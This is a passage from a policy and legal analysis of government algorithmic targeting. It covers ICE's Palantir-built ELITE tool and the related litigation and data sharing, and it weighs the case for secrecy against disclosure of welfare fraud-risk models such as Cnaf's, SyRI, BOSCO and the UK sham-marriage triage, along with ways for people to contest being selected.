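ICE has also hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for managing immigration cases through to departure. The contract is worth about $30 million and runs through 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The platform's publicly described functions include "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", tracking people who leave voluntarily, and logistics. ICE awarded the contract without competition, saying that the work was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver it.

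Procurement records connect the two products only loosely. A $29.9 million addendum to a Palantir contract, which began in September 2025, covers "configuration and engineering services" for ELITE and other ICE tools. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* places ELITE within the same contract as ImmigrationOS and treats it as the larger system's field tool. This inference is reasonable, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues conclude that the precise relationship is unresolved.

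The records don't show whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS, whether the two exchange data, or whether ImmigrationOS calculates a priority score that affects who appears on ELITE's map. The last question matters most for accountability, because if there is such a score, an officer who believes she is choosing freely from the map may be choosing from a list that other software has already ranked. Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, is suing for contracts, training material and presentations that might settle the question, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

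### Address software or targeting tool?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE much more narrowly in its 2025 inventory of AI systems. The entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes large language models that extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS first presumed that the system was high-impact, then determined that it wasn't. It reasoned that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions, the test for high-impact AI in the White House memorandum M-25-21.

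| | DHS inventory (official record) | User guide (leaked document) | Officer JB (sworn testimony) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Extract addresses from hard-to-read records | Identify and prioritise "high-value targets" | Show how many people are in an area and how likely they are to be there |
| What officers receive | "Enriched leads" that include addresses | A map, dossiers and address scores | A map with pins and probabilities |
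| What officers do next | Review leads and decide which to act on | Confirm that each person is removable | Prefer areas with more people |

All three accounts could be accurate if the inventory covers only the language models and DHS does not regard a map with filters as AI. But DHS's finding would then apply only to the part of ELITE that standardises addresses, not to the part that helps a team choose a neighbourhood. The entry also seems inconsistent, because a lead that officers use to "coordinate enforcement operations" is more than an address in a standard format.

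DHS's best argument is that officers investigate each lead before making an arrest. But if a team went to the apartments because of the pins, ELITE was probably a principal basis for going there, whatever officers checked when they arrived. ICE could compare its search logs with its operation plans to see whether the pins led the team there. According to Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues, it isn't clear that anyone outside the government can challenge the classification, which exempts ELITE from the memorandum's risk-management requirements.

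The testimony is also limited because it came from one officer, who said ICE sometimes uses ELITE to find dense areas. The phrase "target rich" came from a text thread among officers at Woodburn. JB said it meant they had run several licence plates there and found vehicles registered to people with "a criminal or immigration nexus". The phrase is therefore evidence that officers chose an area for its density, but not direct evidence that ELITE's map showed them that density. However, JB suggested that the team had also used ELITE to generate leads.

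### The Woodburn raid

On 30 October 2025, officers in three unmarked SUVs waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn. They broke the window of a van, pulled out a 45-year-old woman and used a facial-recognition app on her. ICE arrested more than 30 people in the raid. The woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-, filed a challenge the same day. ICE had already moved her to a detention centre in Washington State, but released her within days.

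She and a man arrested two weeks earlier then sued on behalf of others in Oregon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Federal law allows an immigration officer to make an arrest without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. The plaintiffs argued that ICE routinely ignored the requirement about escape. ICE replied that these were individual cases and not a policy.

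Judge Mustafa Kasubhai sided with the plaintiffs in February 2026. He found that officers did not ask questions that could establish a risk of escape and instead would "copy and paste language" into their records, according to Courthouse News' *ICE blocked from warrantless arrests in Oregon*. His preliminary injunction requires an individual assessment before each warrantless immigration arrest in Oregon, and monthly reports on those arrests. In June he certified a class of people arrested without a warrant. ICE has appealed both rulings, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

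ICE's reports listed only 13 warrantless arrests from February to early August. Between 5 February and 31 July, ICE arrested 574 people in Oregon, 504 of them outside jails and prisons, according to WorkersRights.News' *Judge finds ICE "routinely violated" his order against warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026). On 2 November, Judge Kasubhai found that ICE had made "significantly more than thirteen" warrantless arrests and had routinely violated his order against them. He did not hold the agency in contempt.

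None of these orders stops ICE from using ELITE. ELITE could make it easier to comply, because officers who pick a named person in advance have time to get an administrative warrant, which ICE's own officials can issue without a judge's approval. The injunction matters most when a team goes to a crowded place and arrests people it didn't know about beforehand.

### Health records

An address that someone gave to get medical care can reach a deportation officer. More than 20 states have sued to stop this sharing of records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that, for the states that had sued, health officials could give the immigration enforcement agency ICE certain details, such as home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status, but only for immigrants without lawful status.

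They sent far more than that. The file they transferred on 7 January 2026 covered millions of people, including some in the country legally, and a file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. Chhabria temporarily halted the sharing in late May. Health officials then sent the larger file again by mistake, and ICE found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). An ICE official declared that staff had deleted the second file without using it for enforcement, but could not promise that they had found every copy.

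Court filings in July also showed that ICE had sent the January file to Palantir through a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged. The Justice Department asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on more categories of noncitizens, and he set an August hearing to clarify which categories his order covered.

These filings are official records establishing that ICE and Palantir had the file, but not that it reached ELITE. Fortune says ELITE uses Medicaid data, but the passages 404 Media quotes from the guide mention only HHS, the department that runs Medicaid and many other programmes. The distinction would matter to someone arrested at an address from her Medicaid file, because she would need to show where officers got the address.

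### Tax records

Tax records have stronger legal protection. The tax code generally keeps them confidential, with an exception for some criminal investigations, but deportation is usually a civil matter. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed on a procedure for ICE to request addresses under the criminal exception. In May a federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement because, as written, it covered only requests that the code allows.

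ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November 2025 another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing policy in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. The exception requires an agency to give the taxpayer's address when it makes a request, so ICE could not lawfully use it just to find someone's address. Litigation over the agreement continued in 2026.

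The two judges examined different things. An agreement can be lawful as written even if agencies make unlawful requests under it. Chhabria's experience with the Medicaid files also suggests this.

### Why the matching law probably doesn't help

The Privacy Act of 1974, one of two federal statutes that seem to fit this situation, bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record without her consent unless an exception applies. One exception is a "routine use", which the agency must announce and which must be compatible with its reason for collecting the record. Using a patient's address to arrest her is hard to justify as a compatible use. But the Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is trying to find can't rely on it, though a citizen whose details were in the Minnesota file may be able to.

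The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act to deal with agencies that compare databases. For a covered "matching program", it requires:

1. a written agreement between the agencies;
2. independent verification of the information before an agency acts against someone because of a match;
3. notice to that person, with an opportunity to contest the findings first.

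These rules are sensible, and similar ones would have stopped Britain's tax authority from suspending child benefit over a flight the claimant never took. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public matching agreement for ELITE and no indication that ICE notified the people it targeted. They suggest that ICE may have broken the law, but say the public record doesn't confirm that ELITE is a matching program.

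The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act is unlikely to cover data matches used to find people for deportation. Apart from matches of federal personnel and payroll records, it covers comparisons that check eligibility for federal benefits, check compliance with benefit rules, or recover money owed to benefit programmes. Finding someone's home in order to arrest her is none of these. The Act also inherits the Privacy Act's restriction to citizens and permanent residents. An agency may therefore have to give notice before it cuts a citizen's benefits because of a data match, but not before it uses a similar match to arrest an immigrant at home.

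Advance notice of an arrest would allow people to disappear in many cases, as ICE would object, but that isn't a reason to drop the second duty. An official could verify a person's address and current immigration status without telling her. A separate duty, to assess a system's effects on privacy, doesn't depend on the definition of matching. Loftus reports that the government never published the legally required assessment for ELITE, although the app is standard on deportation officers' phones and some new hires had access before completing their background checks.

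### From a crowded map to a stop

Immigration officers can question a passer-by without any suspicion if she is free to walk away. To stop her, they need reasonable suspicion that she is in the country unlawfully. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Border Patrol agents could not stop a car merely because its occupants looked Mexican.

A map can give officers a reason to visit an area without giving them a reason to stop anyone in it. Suppose 4,000 people live in a neighbourhood and ELITE shows 200 of them. Even if every address is correct and everyone shown is deportable, a resident chosen at random has only a 5% chance of being one of them. To stop someone, an officer needs something that distinguishes that person from the other residents.

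*Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* made this requirement less certain. A judge in Los Angeles had barred stops based only on some combination of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed, without giving reasons.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed, writing separately that ethnicity alone can't justify a stop but can count alongside other facts. One fact he cited was that about 10% of people in the Los Angeles area were in the country illegally. On that reasoning, ICE could offer a dense ELITE map as one fact among several. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the four factors describe a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Her objection seems even stronger for a map, because an area's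 density is the same for everyone in it.

The Supreme Court's order was temporary and left the requirement of reasonable suspicion in place. In September 2026 a federal judge in Alabama blocked officers from detaining construction workers without reasonable suspicion, according to a Bloomberg Law post quoted in *ICE Accused of Continuing Warrantless Arrests in Oregon* (lamplighter, 2026), an entry on a news-sharing site.

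A licence-plate check provides better evidence than a map because it concerns a particular vehicle. The Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) that police who know a car's owner has lost his licence may usually assume that he is driving. An immigration officer could make a similar argument about an owner with no legal status. But the check gives no information about passengers. Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, defended questioning such people in January 2026. She said that ICE always does "targeted enforcement" and may ask those around a target to prove who they are. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that standing near an operation is hardly evidence of being in the country illegally.

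### What a detained person can find out

The main record of an immigration arrest is a form called the I-213, on which the officer describes how he came across the person. In July 2026 an officer whom the court calls J.G. sat in a Walmart car park in southern Oregon looking up plates, and one matched. He and his partner got a warrant for the driver, followed the car to a lake and arrested both the driver and his passenger. J.G. wrote that he had known the passenger's name and immigration status before the stop, but he admitted in court that he hadn't (OPB, *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests*, 2026).

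The government's lawyer called this a mistake. OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026) reports that Kasubhai found J.G. had lied to make the arrest look lawful, and that this cast doubt on every I-213 from Oregon. In another case, the form gave the wrong vehicle and place, and the judge concluded that ICE had arrested the wrong man, who was detained from June until 10 September.

Even an accurate form might not mention ELITE. The public learned of the app's possible role in Woodburn because Kasubhai ordered the officers involved to testify in court. Few detainees' cases get to that stage. OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) reports that lawyers reached only five of the more than 30 people arrested in the raid, and that all five were released after their detentions were ruled unlawful.

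Records held by another agency can sometimes show how officers selected a person. The UW Center for Human Rights compared an I-213 from Puyallup, Washington, with a log from the state police. The log showed that a federal user had looked up the owner of a pickup truck at 9:55 one morning in September 2025 and received a name and address a second later. Officers made the arrest at about 10:20. The researchers could reconstruct that selection because the state kept its own record of the query. A search on ELITE, by contrast, may leave a record only with ICE and Palantir.

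Kasubhai's November order gives people arrested in Oregon more information about their arrests. ICE must hand over unredacted arrest reports, warrants and the underlying evidence within seven days of a good-faith request by the plaintiffs' lawyers. It must also provide body-camera footage of arrests since 1 September, or state under oath that none exists. These records should show whether officers had a warrant for an arrest. They may not show why the team went to that street, which filters it used or who else was on the map. Even with that information, a detainee would face the strict limits that US courts place on claims of selective enforcement.

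## Secrecy and the risk of gaming

When someone asks an agency how it ranks people, it often replies that an answer would help cheats. France's family-benefits fund, Cnaf, kept its live model secret until January 2026. In a parliamentary question, Saintoul, in *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF*, asked the government for the code and a full list of variables. The government replied in October 2023 that Cnaf had to be careful, because ill-intentioned people could use the information to get round its checks. The argument runs like this:

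1. People who know the criteria will change their behaviour to avoid selection.
2. The change will hide violations without reducing them.
3. The agency will lose more from the violations it misses than the public gains from scrutinising the criteria.
4. The agency should therefore keep the criteria secret.

The first premise is true only of people who know they are breaking a rule, since someone who has misunderstood a form has no reason to hide the mistake. According to the government's reply to Saintoul, checks in 2021 found 740,000 overpayments, of which 43,000, or 6%, were fraudulent. The true share of fraud is probably higher, because intent is hard to prove, and the fraudulent cases may involve more money. Even so, most of the overpayments Cnaf finds seem to come from people who would not try to evade a check.

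The government was especially worried about sophisticated fraud, which Cnaf handles through a separate national service. Cnaf reports that this service found 30% of the fraud cases detected in 2024, compared with 26% for the risk model. Cnaf can publish the model and still keep the service's methods secret.

### What a cheat could change

Whether the second premise holds depends on the variable. Cnaf's published weights make it possible to check, here for the 11-variable model:

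| Characteristic | Effect on the odds | How a dishonest recipient could avoid it | What happens to the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child over 19 at home | × 2.1 | She can't change the child's age | Nothing |
| Partner listed as not working, who secretly has a job | × 1.3, against × 0.8 if both work | Declare the job | It ends |
| Repeated downward corrections to pre-filled income, averaging over €150 a month | × 2.9 | Make smaller corrections | It shrinks, but is harder to find |
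| Self-employed income | × 1.8 | Leave it out | It stays hidden |

A recipient could remove her 20-year-old child from her file, but she would usually lose the benefits that depend on the child. Misreporting a partner's job is even less of a concern, because Cnaf raises the score of couples with a non-working partner on the grounds that they often forget to report when the partner finds work. A couple hiding a job can avoid the increase by declaring it, which is what Cnaf wants.

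The variable for corrections is the best case for secrecy. Suppose a woman's benefit falls by a euro for every euro she earns, and she falsely lowers her pre-filled income by €400 a month. If she knows the threshold, she can lower her income by €149 instead. She then takes less, but over six months she still gets almost €900 she isn't owed, and the multiplier no longer applies. Publication may also discourage honest recipients from correcting the state's mistakes, because they fear a check. Secrecy would hide the penalty for correcting a mistake from them, but wouldn't remove it.

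Someone who never declares her self-employed income also avoids a multiplier. But even before Cnaf published anything, she had a much stronger reason to hide it, because declaring it would reduce her benefits.

An agency can limit the damage by changing its variables or by keeping some checks random. Cnaf draws 6,000 files at random every year, so no recipient can reduce her chance of a check to zero by studying the weights.

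### Cnaf publishes its model

La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code in 2022, and Cnaf refused. The French commission on access to administrative documents then advised that people were entitled to the earlier versions in full. In March 2023 Cnaf released versions from 2010 and 2014, but withheld some of the 2014 variables because the live model might still use them. It also withheld the 2018 version, which was the live model.

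That was at least consistent with a fear of gaming, but Cnaf's position in January 2026 was not. On 15 January it published the code for its new model. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending the secrecy of the older model before France's highest administrative court. The group asked for that version again on 28 January and had received no answer two days later. By then the old model was of little use to a cheat, since any variables it shared with the new one were already public. The old model gave higher scores to claimants from outside the EU, which a cheat can hardly exploit but a court hearing a discrimination claim would want to know about. A table of the old model's variables and weights is now public too.

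The model that CNAF was willing to publish also performed better than the one it had kept secret. In tests between April and July 2025, the new 17-variable model found the targeted overpayments more often, and found more money per file, according to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). This isn't surprising, because the old model was fitted to data from 2015 to 2017, but it is evidence that an agency can have a model it can publish without accepting a worse one.

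Those tests took place before publication, so they can't show whether people have since learned to evade the model. Cnaf could check whether corrections just below €150 have become unusually common since January 2026, as they should have if recipients are exploiting the €150 threshold. The annual random checks could also show whether serious overpayments have become more common among low scorers. In April 2026 Cnaf was still presenting the online code as a transparency measure, which suggests it had seen no immediate disaster, though three months is too short to show much.

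Publication also benefits the agency. A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee had recommended sharing the model's documentation widely, in plain language, to limit suspicion and allow an informed debate. La Quadrature du Net, which used Cnaf's documents against it in court, welcomed the release but said transparency alone was not enough.

### SyRI

The Dutch government took secrecy much further with SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "risk indication system"), which linked government records to find possible benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces the system to a 2003 agreement between several public bodies. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, criticised the later SyRI legislation because it hardly limited the data officials could collect, but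 Parliament passed it without debate.

The tax authority, the social affairs ministry, the police, prosecutors, benefits bodies and municipalities could all take part. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of data. A project worked like this:

1. The participating bodies and the ministry chose a risk model, a set of indicators of possible fraud.
2. The bodies sent their records to a foundation called the Information Bureau.
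3. The bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and kept a separate file that linked the codes to people.
4. Software compared the coded records with the risk model and listed the suspicious cases.
5. The bureau restored the identities in those cases and sent them to the ministry.
6. The ministry looked for connections between the cases and sent risk reports to the participating bodies.

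The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or a person who has several garages and has owned several vehicles. It kept secret the risk models, the comparison algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis. It refused to give this information even to Parliament, in case it became public.

In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion to publish the algorithms or, failing that, to have experts audit them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, strongly advised against the motion and warned that offenders could adapt their behaviour. The party never filed it. Her warning was a reason not to publish the algorithms but a much weaker reason to refuse an audit, since auditors could have examined them in confidence.

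Some indicators would be easy to game if they were disclosed. If officials treat low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, someone falsely claiming to live there can leave the tap running. But AlgorithmWatch points out that a household may also use little water because it collects rainwater, lives frugally or has a broken meter. If the indicator is secret, that household won't know to explain its low water use.

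### The 2020 judgment

Six organisations, including a trade union and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour on 5 February. It tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only where necessary in a democratic society.

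The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. It then had to decide whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the court found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. The law didn't state which facts could justify calling someone a higher risk. It allowed officials to use almost any personal data, and it didn't require them to tell people that they had been the subject of a risk report.

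Secrecy also damaged the state's defence. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet, while the state said it only compared existing files. The court saw no sign that SyRI used data mining or deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), but the law allowed both. The state told the judges nothing about the secret components beyond what it had already published, so it was asking them to take its word that the system was proportionate.

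The court also saw a risk that SyRI, which the state had used only in poor neighbourhoods, would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. The court didn't find that SyRI had discriminated, and it could hardly have done so without seeing the risk models. The state had also not assessed the data-protection risks of each project separately.

The court held that a risk report significantly affects a person, which is also an issue in the Cnaf case. It did not need to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and left that question open. It also declined to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, so the claimants won without learning how SyRI had chosen people.

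The government didn't appeal, and stopped using SyRI. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the judgment has few direct implications for other systems, and that a court might approve a similar one if the state were more open about it. They also note that SyRI apparently never had much success in finding fraud. If so, the third premise of the gaming argument was especially weak here, because cheats who learned the criteria could not have prevented many detections.

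### Explanations and trade secrets

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered a different reason for secrecy, the protection of trade secrets, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached the result, and the agency cited trade secrets as a reason not to disclose this.

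The court held that someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so sending her a complex formula isn't enough. The company might, for example, tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

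This kind of explanation is also the most useful to a cheat. Cnaf could safely tell a household that it would have scored lower without a 20-year-old at home, but telling it that smaller corrections wouldn't have counted would reveal how to game the score. A benefits agency would therefore probably rely on a different part of the GDPR, which lets legislatures restrict people's rights to protect inspections and social security. The court didn't rule on that exception, but its procedure would work well for claims about gaming, because a judge could examine each variable and withhold only those a cheat could use.

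The ruling concerns a right to have automated decisions explained, so an agency may not have to explain its selection score if it persuades a court that the score isn't a decision.

### BOSCO

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the source code of a program called BOSCO to Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies. BOSCO checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio had asked for the code after finding that the program rejected some people who qualified. The government had objected that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and create security risks, and lower courts had agreed. The Supreme Court held that these objections did not outweigh the public's right to information about how the state decides who gets a benefit.

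BOSCO is a poor precedent for publishing a risk score, however. It applies eligibility rules that are already public in law, so a household that knows them can only meet them or lie about its circumstances. Access to the code mainly lets people check that the program follows the law. No law lists the correct variables for a risk score, so publishing its code can give a cheat new information. But outside scrutiny is also more important for a risk score, because nobody can check it against a statute.

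### Sham marriages

The UK Home Office has a stronger case for secrecy. It uses a triage tool to rate couples red or green when they plan to marry and at least one partner may gain an immigration advantage. A red rating can lead to an investigation into whether the marriage is a sham. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an equality assessment showing that couples with a partner of some nationalities, such as Bulgarian or Albanian, received red ratings more often than others. The Home Office has disclosed that one criterion is the age gap between the partners. It has refused to disclose others because it says people could use them to evade immigration control.

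A genuine couple can't change their ages, but someone who arranges sham marriages for money can choose which people to pair, and can learn from one case how to present the next. So a trait that is fixed for most people may be easy to alter for the people the agency most wants to catch. The second premise of the gaming argument is plausible here, because pairing partners of similar ages would hide the sham without making the marriage genuine.

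That still doesn't justify keeping everything secret. The Home Office could publish, for each nationality, how many couples it investigated and how many of those marriages it accepted as genuine. An organiser would learn little from this, since she can't change a client's nationality, but the public could see which nationalities face the most mistaken investigations. An independent auditor could then examine the secret criteria to find out what caused any disparity.

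### Who should see what

Agencies often treat disclosure as a choice between publishing everything and showing nobody. The gaming argument is about people who might use the information to cheat, so it says little against showing a model to an auditor or a judge. A more reasonable division would be:

| Information | Public | Auditor | Court | Person selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, target and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
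| Precision and error rates, by group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variables and weights | Yes, except those that would help people hide violations | All | All that bear on the case | Those that raised her score, at least after the check |
| Current cut-off | Usually not | Yes | If relevant | After the check, if relevant |
| Individual files and search logs | No | Yes, with safeguards | Those in the case | Her own |

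The agency should have to justify each exception in the public column by showing how someone could use the variable to hide a violation. Age would rarely pass that test, but the exact threshold for income corrections might. Some exceptions could also expire. An agency has much less reason to hide a model it no longer uses, unless the replacement has the same weaknesses.

If only the judge can see a model, the claimant's lawyer may miss the best argument against its variables, and the judge may not know which statistical questions to ask. A court can reduce these risks by letting the claimant's lawyer or an independent expert see the model in confidence. Confidential access is still less fair than full access, so an agency should need a specific reason for it.

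The risk of telling people why they were selected depends on when they are told as well as what they are told. If an inspector suspects that a couple has invented a separation, telling them before the visit which records seemed inconsistent could give them time to prepare a story. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the visit is over. French law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them. Forteza reminded the government of this duty in a question about Cnaf, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*. But Cnaf denies that its score is a decision, so a recipient can't rely on the duty to find out why an inspector came. Even a full explanation of her score might not give her the evidence she needs to contest it.

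### What registers reveal

Several governments now keep public registers of the algorithms they use. People can learn from a register that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask for its records. But an accurate entry can still leave out the important part of a system. The US inventory entry for ELITE, for example, mentions the software that extracts addresses but not the map that immigration officers can use to choose where to go.

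An entry for SyRI would have looked adequate in many registers without disclosing which facts made someone suspicious or how often the suspicion was wrong. The government could have truthfully listed the system's purpose, its legal basis, the participating bodies and all 17 categories of data, and added that officials examined the results before anyone opened an investigation.

Cnaf's published weights reveal far more than that. But they don't show how likely a check is, or how often inspectors visit people whose payments turn out to be correct. Cnaf plans to measure the model's results in use, including the share of checks that find an overpayment and the groups that are overrepresented among those checked. It has promised to share these figures with its ethics committee. Publishing them would give cheats almost no help, and the public could learn more from them about the harm the system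 does than from the source code.

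## Who can contest being selected

Suppose a benefits agency checks every recipient whom a model scores above 0.50. A woman who receives a disability benefit scores 0.54, so an inspector visits her. He finds that she forgot to report a small pension and received €900 too much. She later learns that she would have scored 0.41 without the model's variable for disability, and so would not have been checked. She agrees that she owes the money, so an appeal against the debt would fail.

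The recipient's complaint is that the agency treated her disability as a reason to investigate her, while it left alone recipients without a disability who had made the same mistake. Nobody has a right to keep an overpayment secret, but she is objecting to how the agency chose her. Most people would readily see the strength of this objection if the inspector had found nothing, and whether the agency could lawfully choose her can't depend on what he found afterwards.

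### Finding, selection and system

| Challenge to | What she would argue | Who can usually bring it | What she could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | She owes nothing, or less | The person with the debt, penalty or removal order | A corrected or cancelled finding |
| The selection | The agency had no lawful reason to choose her | A selected person who learns why, if some body will hear her | A declaration, damages, sometimes cancellation of the finding |
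| The system | The agency may not rank anyone this way | People affected and, in many countries, associations or regulators | An order to stop or change the ranking |

The woman in the example can't use the first route. She needs evidence about her own score to challenge her selection, whereas a challenge to the system requires evidence about how the agency treats disabled people in general. For that challenge, it doesn't matter much whether she herself would have avoided a visit.

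Someone cleared by an inspector often has little financial reason to challenge the selection or the system. A lawyer may take a case about a €10,000 debt for a share of the proceeds, but is unlikely to take one where the only harm was an unpleasant inspection. This is one reason associations bring so many of the challenges to ranking systems.

### What a challenge needs

Stewart describes five points at which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail, one for each thing a claimant needs: notice, evidence, a forum, a standard and a remedy.

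People need notice first because they can't dispute a score they don't know about. A letter opening a check could state whether the recipient was selected through a tip, a random draw, a data match or a score. This would help honest recipients know which questions to ask while revealing very little to cheats.

Her evidence needs to include her score, the effect of the disability variable and the cut-off on the day. If the agency can check only a limited number of files, she also needs the ranking. Suppose it checked the top 1,000 files and hers was number 800. Without the variable, her file might have been number 900 and still been checked, or number 1,300 and not been checked.

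She also needs a forum that has the power to review why she was selected. A tribunal that hears appeals about debts may regard the reason for a visit as irrelevant. The US Tax Court generally takes that view. In *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), it declined to examine the IRS's motives for the audit behind a tax demand, but it allowed for exceptions where there is substantial evidence of unconstitutional conduct.

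The forum then needs a standard for deciding whether a selection was lawful. If a statute lets the agency check whomever it likes, almost any reason for selecting someone is lawful. Equality law can supply a standard by requiring the agency to justify the weight it gives to disability. The agency might reply that disability benefits have complicated rules and produce more errors. The person selected could then ask whether the agency would find about as many errors without using disability as a variable.

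Choosing a remedy is the hardest part. A court could cancel her debt, which would give the agency a strong reason to behave better, but cancellation helps only people who have a debt. When the Dutch government reversed DUO's student-grant findings, at a cost of €47 million, it did nothing for the roughly two-thirds of visited students whose home visits had found no misuse. The same money would have paid all 26,800 visited students about €1,750 each. A fixed payment for every unlawful check would match the injury better, although it would do less than cancellation for people whose findings rest on evidence the agency should never have had.

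### What 168 legal cases show

Stewart tested how much evidence matters by collecting 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas including employment, credit, policing and government benefits. Stewart counted a case as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction for the claimant, or a formal finding by a regulator. 120 of the 168 cases had reached an outcome.

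| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Claimants with any access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, or 93%. The one success without access involved California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass account lockouts after public and political pressure. All six failures with full access were suits against online platforms, and Stewart attributes them to a US law that shields platforms from liability. Detailed explanations seemed to make no difference, since all four claimants who received one but had no access to evidence lost.

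The gap is enormous, but it probably reflects which cases people bring more than the effect of access. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove. Judges may order disclosure in cases that already look strong, and a defendant who has to disclose something embarrassing may settle. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and doesn't claim that access causes success.

The coding adds to the problem. One researcher coded every case and checked the results only by recoding 50 of them two weeks later. In borderline cases, a claimant who could state a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, while one with only a general claim counted as having none. This rule could therefore have put some claims in the access group because they were stronger.

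Stewart also counts the small group without access inconsistently. The tables give 11 resolved cases in one place and 13 in another, and the case list contains 14. The text describes three cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as failures despite access, but the list records all three as having none. At least five of the 14 seem to have failed because the claimants lacked a forum. Courts sent three disputes with ride-hailing companies to arbitration, and the US Federal Trade Commission took no action on two complaints. The study is reasonable evidence that claimants who win have usually seen something of the system, but an agency or legislature can't use it to estimate how many more people would win if they all had access.

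### Testing a system with altered inputs

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a copy of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file and see how the score changed, without seeing the code. If a change moved her across the cut-off, or by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

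The woman in the example could remove her disability from the model's input and see her score fall from 0.54 to 0.41. She wouldn't need the source code or an expert, and the agency could hardly deny that the variable had affected her score. Lighthouse Reports used the same basic method on Rotterdam's welfare model.

But the result would show only how the model's score changes, and the agency may be able to justify the change. Stewart's tests work best on details that should make no difference, such as an applicant's name, whereas most variables in a benefits score are supposed to affect it. A parent just above Cnaf's cut-off could probably get below it by deleting a 20-year-old child from the file, but that would not be evidence that the model is unlawful. Some altered files would also describe people who could not exist, such as a woman with no disability who still draws a disability benefit.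 And if the agency works down a list, it would have to keep that day's whole ranking to show whether a lower score would have spared the person from selection.

The proposal is also much narrower for enforcement than for hiring or credit. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems, and only after a delay, because cheats could use the tests to learn how to avoid a check. An inspector general would test systems used in criminal investigations. Since an adverse decision triggers the right, a person who is inspected and cleared might not have it.

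An association or ombudsman could make better use of the idea by changing one trait across thousands of files and counting how many people cross the selection threshold. It could then ask for the outcomes of past checks to see whether they justified the weight given to that trait. A legislature that also wanted to help individuals could grant them the right once an investigation ends, whatever the inspector found.

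### American limits on review

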